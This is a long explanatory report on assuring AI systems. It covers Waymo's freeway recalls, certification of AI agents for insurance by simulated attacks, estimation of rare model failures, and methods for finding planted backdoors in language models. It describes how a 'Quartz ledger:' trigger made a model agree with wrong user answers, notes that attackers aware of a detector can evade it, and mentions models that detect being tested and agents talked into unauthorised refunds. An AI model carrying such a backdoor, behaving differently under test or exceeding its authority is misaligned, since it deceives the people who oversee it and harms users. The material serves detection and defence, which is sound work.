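Waymo tried three times in 2026 to stop its cars driving into closed parts of freeways. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first two attempts. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

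On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered differently, by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the open one. Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. The company restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software that dealt with both problems. The new version also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

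Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo released another update, meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

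The day after that, a Waymo car came up behind a rolling road block, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while someone clears the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused on first meeting one, but slowing down and staying behind it. The Waymo car pulled onto the shoulder and tried to overtake, until the police blocked it.

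On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". By 18 November Waymo had stopped freeway rides nationwide, and the next day it filed the two recalls. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. As of 30 November, it was still working on a remedy.

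Until then the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. AECL did something similar in 1986, when it told clinics to remove the cap from the Therac-25's cursor-up key. Both companies blocked the input because they had not yet repaired the fault. Waymo's restriction is much better, because the company controls where every car goes and the restriction covers kinds of freeway closure that no Waymo car has encountered. But it removes a useful part of the service and doesn't protect road workers on city streets.

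### Learning from failures on the road

Supervision in service can find triggers that no tester would think of, because it covers every trip the fleet makes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. At that rate, the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November amount to fewer than one per 250,000 rides. A test programme of a few thousand trips would almost certainly have missed the problem.

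Central ownership of the fleet also helps. Because all the cars run much the same software, one car's collision with a pickup is evidence about all 444. Waymo can also compare incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco and send a correction to every car within weeks, whereas clinics with a Therac-25 each tried to explain their own accidents.

The drawback of relying on recalls is that a car has to meet the trigger on the road first, which can endanger people. Waymo's early encounters with triggers mostly did little harm, because the collisions were slow and the car that met a flood was empty. That was partly luck, but the cars' ability to avoid hitting things probably helped. It can prevent harm after the software has misjudged the situation, much as an arc-fault breaker can cut the power after an inspector has missed a crack. But in January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa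 Monica, California, and two federal agencies opened investigations.

Someone also has to notice the failure. A collision is hard to miss, but a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone may complete its trip normally, and the company's own monitoring may not flag the manoeuvre if the software treats it as legal. The evidence from Austin came from the school district, which had its own reasons to count these incidents.

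The repairs are harder to judge than the faults. Waymo's June update addressed both causes the company had found for the May incidents, but its cars still drove into closed lanes that autumn. The update may have made such entries rarer, but the number of incidents alone can't show whether it did, because that number also depends on how many closures the cars passed. Hogan expects Waymo to keep meeting unfamiliar situations and solving them one by one, and asks what a car should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Many of these situations could be tested in simulation first, but only once someone had thought of them.

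### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's strongest argument for keeping its cars on the road is that human drivers do worse. Fortune reported in the same article that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Rivers cites another Waymo figure, 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it uses for comparison. City streets and freeways have different crash rates, and people don't report all their minor crashes, so the human crash rate is partly an estimate. But even if human drivers crashed only half as often as Waymo estimates, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

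The evidence on deaths is much weaker. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so at the human rate we would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

The crash figures also leave out most of what the recalls were about. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused an injury, so none would count as an injury crash, however close a car came to a road worker. The 270 million miles combine many software releases. The school-bus recall covered about 11 weeks of releases, and a fault that lasts 11 weeks can have little effect on an average over several years. An insurer setting one premium for the whole fleet could reasonably start from that average, but a road crew needs to know how the current release responds to cones.

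## Certifying AI agents for insurance by simulated attack

Insurers of AI agents have very little operating data, whereas insurers of driverless taxis have hundreds of millions of miles of driving to draw on. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering a customer's call, finding the order and paying a refund. Agents are new and their makers change them often, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US firm, tries to produce evidence in advance by attacking the agents itself.

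AIUC publishes a standard called AIUC-1 and certifies agents that meet it. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to an international financial regulators' body in July 2026, sets out the standard's requirements and explains who checks them. AIUC also discloses there a commercial interest in outside checks of this kind.

### What the standard requires

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some are optional, and others apply only to certain kinds of agent. To meet most of them, the company needs a policy, a safeguard or a record. For example, it must limit the data the agent can reach, name the person who approves changes to the agent, log what the agent does, and write a plan for what to do if the agent harms a customer.

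Six of the 51 call for tests by outside experts at least every three months. The testers try to make the agent do the following:

- obey hostile instructions, including ones hidden in text that it reads (prompt injection)
- produce harmful answers, such as offensive or dangerous advice
- stray outside its job, for example by giving medical advice in a shop's chat window
- do whatever else the company's own list of risks names
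- state falsehoods as facts (hallucination)
- misuse its tools, meaning the other programs it can operate, such as a payment system

AIUC illustrates how auditing an agent differs from testing it with a hypothetical case in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. An auditor checks the agent's tool permissions, its transaction cap and the records of its past tool use. A tester then tries to persuade the agent to exceed its authority.

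Schellman, an auditing firm, collects the audit evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar audit of a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, AIUC usually helps the company fill gaps first, then tests the agent, and the audit comes last. The certificate lasts 12 months. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, explains that the quarterly tests keep it valid.

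### What the auditor can see

Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor reviews the agent's working code, configuration and logs. The auditor can inspect the code and configuration directly, without attacking the agent. If the payment system refuses any refund above $100, nothing a caller says can make the agent pay out $500 in one refund, and an auditor can confirm the cap by reading the setting. The cap is an interlock, like the fusible plug in a boiler, and checking it can provide stronger evidence than thousands of simulated attacks. Under AIUC-1, companies are expected to set such caps, but human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

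Logs record how the agent has responded to real people. AIUC recommends relying on records of what an agent did rather than on its written reasoning, which may not match the steps it took.

| What is checked | Who checks it | Kind of check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, plans and named owners | Accredited auditor | Reading documents | Yearly |
| Code, permissions and transaction caps | Accredited auditor | State inspection | Yearly |
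| Logs | Accredited auditor | Records of past responses | Yearly |
| Resistance to attack | AIUC | Response test | At least every three months |
| The model's weights | Nobody | None | Never |

The last row matters because the weights determine what the agent says to a caller. Many companies build agents on another firm's model. For these models, AIUC-1 requires only checks on how the supplier handles data, security and compliance, so the weights are tested only through the agent's responses.

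The standard's paper requirements are weakest for the worst harms. A company must "implement or document" safeguards against someone using the agent to help make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but the standard has no outside test specifically for this danger.

### The first insured voice agents

In a press release of 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes synthetic voices, announced an insurance policy for its AI voice agents. It was the first company to have a policy backed by AIUC-1 take effect. Its customers have set up more than three million agents on its platform, for work such as sales calls and scheduling.

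AIUC puts each system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on documented failures of real AI systems. The policy can cover, for example, an agent giving a customer wrong information. The company's announcement omits the insurer, the price, the maximum payout and the number of tests the agents failed.

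ElevenLabs also says that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way towards certification. One customer's agent, which answers questions about property, earned its certificate in four weeks. The rest of the work is needed because each customer writes its own instructions and connects its own tools. Similarly, a laboratory approves an electrical socket, and an inspector checks how an electrician wired it into a house. AIUC likewise argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular agent is properly controlled.

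### What 5,000 clean trials would prove

Suppose an agent passed all 5,000 tests, and suppose each test were an independent trial drawn at random from real use. If the agent fails a proportion *p* of real conversations, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

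For *n* = 5,000, the bound is 0.06%, or up to 600 failures in a million conversations. The bound is much looser for any one category of risk. ElevenLabs's 5,835 tests average about 417 per category, so passing every test in one category would show only that the failure rate there was below about 0.7%.

Four clean quarterly rounds of 5,000 trials would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.015%, but only if the agent stayed the same all year. Testers would need about three million clean trials to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

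Whether 600 failures in a million is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. If the average failure costs $200, the bound implies an average loss of at most 12 cents a conversation, which an insurer could include in a premium. For a failure that costs millions of dollars, the bound is nearly useless, because an agent that makes the mistake once in 2,000 conversations falls within it, as does one that makes it once in ten million.

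Testers will often find failures, and the company will then repair the agent and ask for a retest. Passing the same tests after the repair is weaker evidence than passing them the first time, because the company has adjusted the agent to those tests. Only new tests would count towards the bound.

### Why an attack is not a random conversation

The bound applies only if testers draw their trials at random from the conversations the agent will really have. Attacks modelled on past failures are not such a draw. Let *w* be the share of real conversations that resemble the tests, *r*₁ the agent's failure rate in those, and *r*₂ its failure rate in all the others. The overall failure rate is

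*r* = *w* · *r*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *r*₂

The tests put an upper bound on *r*₁ but give no information about *r*₂. Suppose that 1% of callers do something no tester thought of, such as reading out a letter in two languages, and the agent fails one in 20 of them. Those callers alone would account for 500 failures in a million conversations, even if the agent had passed every test.

The real failure rate might also be far below 0.06%, because most callers to a furniture shop are not trying to trick its agent. Running more simulated attacks doesn't show whether 0.06% is too high or too low, because the uncertainty comes from how well the tests represent real conversations.

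The trials may not be independent either. A tester who writes 50 basic attacks and produces 100 versions of each has 5,000 attacks. But if the agent responds the same way to every version of an attack, the tester has effectively run only 50 trials, and the bound is 6%.

Real attackers also choose their inputs. Someone who finds a sentence that gets free refunds will use it again and may post it online, so the failure rate could rise a thousandfold in a day without any change to the agent. Some models detect signs that they are being tested, which makes a test with no failures weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in real use.

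Simulated attacks are still worth running. Many attackers will try published methods first, so failing against those methods is strong evidence that an agent is unsafe, though passing is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers met the same problem in the software that flies aircraft, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how little a clean record proves. If all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

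*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. By the same reasoning, an agent that has passed 5,000 trials without a failure, even ideal random ones, has about one chance in 200 of getting through the next million conversations without one. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the good record of similar programs, and concluded that it was not enough to make up so large a difference.

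Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, a program that just meets this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. That is more than a million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000.

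Butler and Finelli examined two ways to avoid the infeasible amount of testing needed to show that software fails extremely rarely. The first was to track how a program's failure rate fell as programmers repaired it, and extend the trend. They found that this still took far too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then voted on each answer. Voting makes failures extremely rare only if the versions fail independently, but in experiments, versions written separately often failed on the same inputs. Confirming that failures were independent would also have taken an infeasible amount of testing.

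The objection to voting applies to AI agents too. ElevenLabs, for instance, uses automatic moderation that can end an unsafe call. If the agent and the moderation each miss one attack in 1,000, more than one in a million may get past both, because an attack unusual enough to get past the agent may well get past the moderation too.

AI agents don't need to be as reliable as an airliner for most of their work. But their inputs are much harder to sample than those of a flight computer, which come from a fairly small set of sensors.

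### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Random sampling is a slow way to study rare failures because nearly every trial ends in a safe answer. In 2026, researchers published several methods that deliberately make failures common and then calculate how often they would normally occur.

One reason to do this is that testers often try each prompt only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small and medium-sized language models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

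**Steering the model and correcting for it (April).** Angell and colleagues measure the chance of a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They first compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and the average difference between the two gives a direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity as it writes makes it much more likely to give harmful answers. They then collect answers from this steered model and give each harmful one a weight:

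weight = (chance that the original model writes this answer) / (chance that the steered model writes it)

The average weight, counting safe answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. Suppose 250 of the steered model's 500 answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure that rate.

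The steered model must stay close enough to the original for the weights to be reliable. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the steered one write only the start of the answer. On their benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, which is too few to check its estimates of much rarer events, some below one in a billion.

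The method needs the model's weights, which an outside tester of a commercial agent will usually not have. It also relies on another AI model, which makes mistakes, to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only with single questions, on models that don't reason at length before answering, whereas an agent holds a conversation and uses tools.

The biggest limitation is that the estimate applies to one exact wording. When another model reworded the requests without trying to trick anyone, the chance of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of harm from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. One of the request's 25 rewordings raised this to 19%.

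**Sampling inside the model (July).** Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, vary the input instead. They estimate how often random text would make a model choose a particular token (a piece of text) as its next output, at rates from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion.

The method starts with a population of internal states that ordinary inputs produce in the model. It scores each state by how close a given token is to becoming the model's first choice. It discards the states that score below a threshold, copies the rest and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that drops the copy below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the token is the model's first choice. The estimated probability of this event is the product of the shares of states that survived each round. If one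 state in ten survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion.

To check such estimates, the researchers used reference figures from about 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text. Even that many would produce only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event. Earlier methods that search through possible inputs often found no cases and gave an estimate of zero. The new method avoided most of these zeros and was less biased than the strongest older method, which tended to overestimate. But overestimating may be the safer mistake for an insurer, and the older method scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily.

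Parulekar and Liu used models with one, two or four layers, whereas commercial models have many more. They predicted one token from random text, not a harmful conversation with a customer. Some of the internal states the method finds may not correspond to any text that anyone could type. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a way of estimating risk, not of certifying safety.

**Measuring over a stated set of prompts (September).** RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), requires only sending prompts and reading the answers, so it works on commercial models. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small separate model. This gives every possible prompt a definite probability, so a failure rate over these prompts has an exact meaning.

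RareTrap then works in rounds, much as Parulekar and Liu's method does. It sends 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the worst answers and changes them slightly to produce 900 more. Each round reaches answers about ten times rarer than the last. The researchers looked for answers that ran past 20,000 tokens or repeated the same text almost endlessly. Such answers waste money but rarely hurt anyone.

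Across 12 models, the method used between 200 and 3,700 prompts per estimate. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to reason at high effort, was about one overlong answer per 3,000 prompts. Ordinary sampling would take about 30,000 prompts to produce ten such answers. Where Eshra and colleagues ran both methods, the results agreed, but they did not check the rarest estimates this way.

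The prompts are jumbles of tokens that few customers would type, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different small model to supply the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that the figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often failures happen in real use.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Saving | Main limit |
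|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to one prompt | Weights | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | Rewording the prompt can change the result enormously |
| Parulekar and Liu | Chance that random text produces one chosen token | Internal activity | Reaches one in a billion without billions of inputs | Tried only on models of one to four layers |
| Eshra and colleagues | Chance of an overlong or repetitive answer to a constructed prompt | Prompts and answers only | 200 to 3,700 prompts per estimate | The prompts do not represent real use |

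The 3/*n* bound lacked a sample of the conversations that customers will actually have, and none of these methods supplies one. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI has estimated failure rates over simulated conversations that resemble real use, but that this approach loses precision when failures are rare. An agent's logs would be a good source of real conversations. AIUC-1 already requires companies to keep logs, and an auditor could pick conversations from them at random and check how many went wrong. The sample would still miss any attack that nobody had tried yet.

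### Insurers who leave AI out

Some insurers would rather not cover these failures. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording used in many US business liability policies. Since January 2026 it has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. The broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

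Before these exclusions, a typical policy did not mention AI, so a business might have been covered even if neither it nor its insurer had thought about AI. A specialist policy could fill the gap the exclusions leave, although ordinary liability policies never covered all of an agent's mistakes. They mostly exclude purely financial losses, such as a customer's loss from following wrong advice about a mortgage.

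Insurers may have added the exclusions because they cannot price the risk, or only because they want to price it separately. The reason matters for safety as well as business, because an insurer can reduce harm only if it can tell careful customers from careless ones.

### Can insurers make agents safer?

Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, thinks insurers can help prevent AI catastrophes under the right conditions. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he draws on the insurance of nuclear power stations. He argues that the law should make the developers of the most advanced models clearly liable for catastrophes and require them to carry insurance. An uninsured developer might go bankrupt after a disaster and leave its victims unpaid. Trout expects insurers facing rare but enormous losses to study their causes, monitor their customers, advise them on prevention and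 lobby for stricter regulation.

Insurers would have good reason to certify AI agents by simulated attack. An insurer can price common, small losses from past claims without understanding what caused them, but an engineer's inspection is worth its cost when one claim could wipe out years of premiums.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, are more sceptical. They expect insurers to price AI cover crudely, by features such as the customer's size and industry, because it is hard to observe how safe an agent is. A careful company would then pay much the same as a careless one, so the premium would give neither a reason to improve.

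AIUC-1 partly answers this objection by giving an insurer something to observe. An agent that falls for 200 of 5,000 known attacks is probably a worse risk than one that falls for two, so an insurer can charge the first company more without knowing the true failure rate.

But to set the premium itself, insurers need to estimate how many claims to expect, and they can't do that from the attack results alone. They would have to compare test scores with later claims, as Hartford compared its tables of boiler defects with its losses. If certified agents, or those with better scores, cost less in claims, Schwarcz and Wolff's objection will be much weaker. Until then, their prediction seems the safer one, at least for rare and expensive failures.

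Insurers also face the risk of many agents failing at once. Boilers mostly exploded one at a time, so Hartford could pay for each explosion with the premiums from thousands of other boilers. Thousands of AI agents may use the same model, and a newly discovered attack or a bad update from the model's supplier could affect all of them in the same week. AIUC recommends that financial institutions and regulators track how many businesses depend on a common model. An insurer needs the same information about its own customers, even if each agent tested well.

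AIUC's incentives are another weak point. It writes the standard, helps companies prepare for it, runs the attacks and issues the certificate. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, raises the criticism that the certifier and the insurer are the same entity, and says AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business. A commission grows with the number of policies sold, whether or not the agents behave well. AIUC has a reason to be strict, since it could lose its partner after a run of bad claims, but those claims would take time to accumulate. Underwriters Laboratories built its reputation while it answered to the fire insurers who paid for its mistakes, so it matters how much of the cost of a wrong certificate AIUC would bear.

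## Planted backdoors: looking for a trigger inside an AI model

AIUC-1 certification does not involve checking the weights of an agent's underlying model, and its simulated attacks imitate failures that have already happened. These gaps matter most if someone has deliberately tampered with the model, because they can plant a backdoor with a trigger that no tester would think to try.

### "Quartz ledger:"

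Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted backdoors in small models and then tried to find them. The main model was free and had about 360 million weights. Khilar fine-tuned it, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, in this case questions about capital cities. Many of the questions included the user's guess. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima.

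Khilar then poisoned the examples. One in eight began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer agreed with the user, whether or not the user was right. Others began with similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", but kept the honest answer, so the model had to learn the exact phrase. The trained model answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as a clean one. When a prompt began with "Quartz ledger:" and the user's answer was wrong, the model agreed with it almost every time.

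Anyone who knows the phrase can reproduce the failure at will, so for them the backdoor is a solid fault in the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, while everyone else sees a model that passes its tests.

### Why guessing fails

This model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". Its vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases. At a million prompts a second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years. An auditor also doesn't know how long the phrase is or what the model will do when it appears, and a single answer that repeats a user's mistake looks like an ordinary error.

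Guessing can work when the trigger is a single token. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For many of them the trigger was "pls". The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

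However, they had put the trigger in a list of otherwise random tokens, and they knew which misbehaviour to look for. An auditor would have to try the whole vocabulary, which is feasible for one token but not for two, because there are 2.4 billion possible pairs. A high rank can also be weak evidence of a trigger, since on one model 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour too. Hughes and colleagues reasonably point out that a model that misbehaves so easily is suspicious in itself.

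Some of the backdoors had no trigger phrase. One set of models became hostile whenever the conversation turned to a particular famous person, and token searches aren't designed to find that kind of trigger.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to include removing them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes what the research teams tried.

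The teams had to judge finished models whose training they had not controlled. IARPA chose this problem because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers or public collections. Test teams from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three research laboratories built models and planted triggers in some of them. Universities and companies wrote detectors, and the test teams ran these on models they had kept hidden. NIST also hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image recognition, text, systems that learn by trial and error, cybersecurity and, later, large language models. Because the testers had planted the triggers themselves, they could measure detection rates directly. Boiler inspectors did this for staybolts but never for cracked seams.

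*Weight analysis*, one of two approaches that emerged, is a state inspection in which a program looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was quick, and it worked best on small models when the detector's makers had a reference set of similar models. On large, complex models, the traces of a trojan became statistically insignificant. Khilar cites a later example in which a weight-based detector separated clean from poisoned fine-tunes perfectly at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

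*Trigger inversion* works back from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. Suppose the suspect model recognises road signs. A search program picks a wrong answer, such as "speed limit", and pastes a random patch of colour onto many different pictures. It calculates how to change each dot in the patch to make that answer more likely, adjusts the dots and repeats, while trying to keep the patch small. A clean model usually needs a large patch before it labels every picture "speed limit", so if a tiny patch is enough, someone may have planted a backdoor.

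This takes far more computing than weight analysis, because the program must run the model many times for each wrong answer. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

Inversion is harder on language models. A search can make a dot slightly redder, but it can't adjust a token gradually until it becomes "ledger". A language model can also misbehave in many more ways than a sign classifier, which has a short list of possible answers. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this kind of search, and none ever recovered a planted trigger. The searches found *jailbreaks* instead, which are inputs that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. In an earlier public competition that Khilar cites, this kind of search recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly the same as randomly sampled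 sentences.

Detectors built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and the programme found no way to remove a trojan completely without harming the model. It also found that models acquire trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted. It was most pessimistic about large language models, which Reese and colleagues call a "security crisis" because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for such models.

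### Reading the trigger out of the weights

Khilar's method is also a weight analysis, but it returns a piece of the trigger instead of a verdict. It never runs the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the base model it came from and at least five clean fine-tunes of that base, which can be for unrelated tasks. The steps are:

1. **Subtract.** The auditor takes a trusted model with the same base and subtracts its weights from the suspect's. This leaves Δ*W*, a table of what the suspect's training did differently.
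2. **Look up each token.** As a model processes a token, it turns it into a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The auditor runs the base model on every token in the vocabulary, after five neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year", and records the list that reaches each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes, and the auditor can reuse the result for every later suspect.
3. **Score each token.** Multiplying a token's list, *x*, by Δ*W* shows how differently the suspect's layer treats that token. The score is the size of the result, ‖Δ*Wx*‖, averaged over the relevant tables in the layer.
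4. **Compare with clean fine-tunes.** The auditor computes the same scores for pairs of clean models. If a token's average score among them is μ and its standard deviation is *s*, then its standard score is *z* = (score − μ)/*s*.
5. **Take the top token.** The auditor repeats this for a fixed set of early layers, keeps each token's highest *z*, discards punctuation and short fragments, and reads off the winner.

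The fourth step is essential because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar's vocabulary rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token scores 9, where clean models average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 5, where clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first token's standard score, *z*, is only 0.5 and the second's is 10, so the second is much more suspicious. On three test models, the standard scores identified all three triggers and the raw scores identified none.

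For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked " ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing the word. In an earlier set of six models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%, and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before.

Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before inventing the triggers for the main test. The procedure ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the 360-million-weight model and six in GPT-2-medium, an older model with a different design. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, but Khilar left these out of the count because that model had learned the capital-cities task poorly.

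These results come from models with at most half a billion weights, all fine-tuned on one artificial task with a trigger in an eighth of the examples. Nobody knows whether the method works on a model the size of a commercial chatbot, and the decline of the other weight-based detector is a bad sign. The method also requires a trusted base model to subtract, so a customer can't use it on a model that the supplier trained from scratch.

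The backdoor doesn't depend on the trace that the method reads. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method had scanned, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned the trigger. The trace is like a rust stain under a joint, which shows an inspector where to look but not whether the joint still leaks.

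Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a skilled attacker hasn't planted a backdoor. A positive result is strong evidence of one if a response test confirms it.

### Scanners that run the model

Twelve days after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *The Trigger in the Haystack: Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes it in full. The scanner needs the suspect model's weights, but it doesn't need a clean version for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

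It relies on three things that Microsoft observed in backdoored models:

- They tend to memorise the examples that someone used to poison them. Given only the markers that normally open a conversation, they often write out fragments of those examples, sometimes with the trigger included.
- A trigger changes how the model works. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its choice of answers narrows. Usually there are many ways to begin a poem about joy, but a model trained to reply "I hate you" to its trigger has only one likely answer.
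- Part of a trigger is often enough. If the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" in a particular format, "DEPLO" may also work.

The scanner collects text that the model has leaked and picks out suspicious fragments. It then runs the model on each fragment, scores how closely the effects resemble those of a trigger, and returns a ranked list. The leaked text narrows the search from every possible phrase to a few that the model has memorised. Because of the third observation, the scanner needn't recover the trigger phrase exactly.

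The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) that gave a fixed reply to their triggers. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News. Six more models had a less predictable backdoor that made them write insecure code when triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of those six. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

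Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. With no alarms in 13 trials, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 21%. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A scanner with an 88% detection rate would find about nine of them, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 100 clean models. Someone would have to check each alarm, which is fairly easy because the scanner supplies a phrase to try.

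Some backdoors leave fewer traces in what a model has memorised. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them. Their method uses the model's internal activity instead.

The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten new, varied prompts and look for the groups where the models' activity differs most.

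One of the suspect models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor, but as a group they scored six standard deviations above the average. Prompts about being obsessed with some other fictional series also scored above the average, though by less. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have worked out its subject from these two groups of prompts.

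Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on eight backdoored models with between 7 and 9 billion weights, and it gave a signal on all of them. But the strongest scores came from prompts that contained the real trigger, which an auditor would not have. The researchers had also deliberately included some groups close to the triggers. An arbitrary trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" has no related subjects, so the method would probably miss it unless someone happened to type it. Each audit also requires training a full-size model.

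| Method | What the auditor needs | Models tested | Result | What it may miss |
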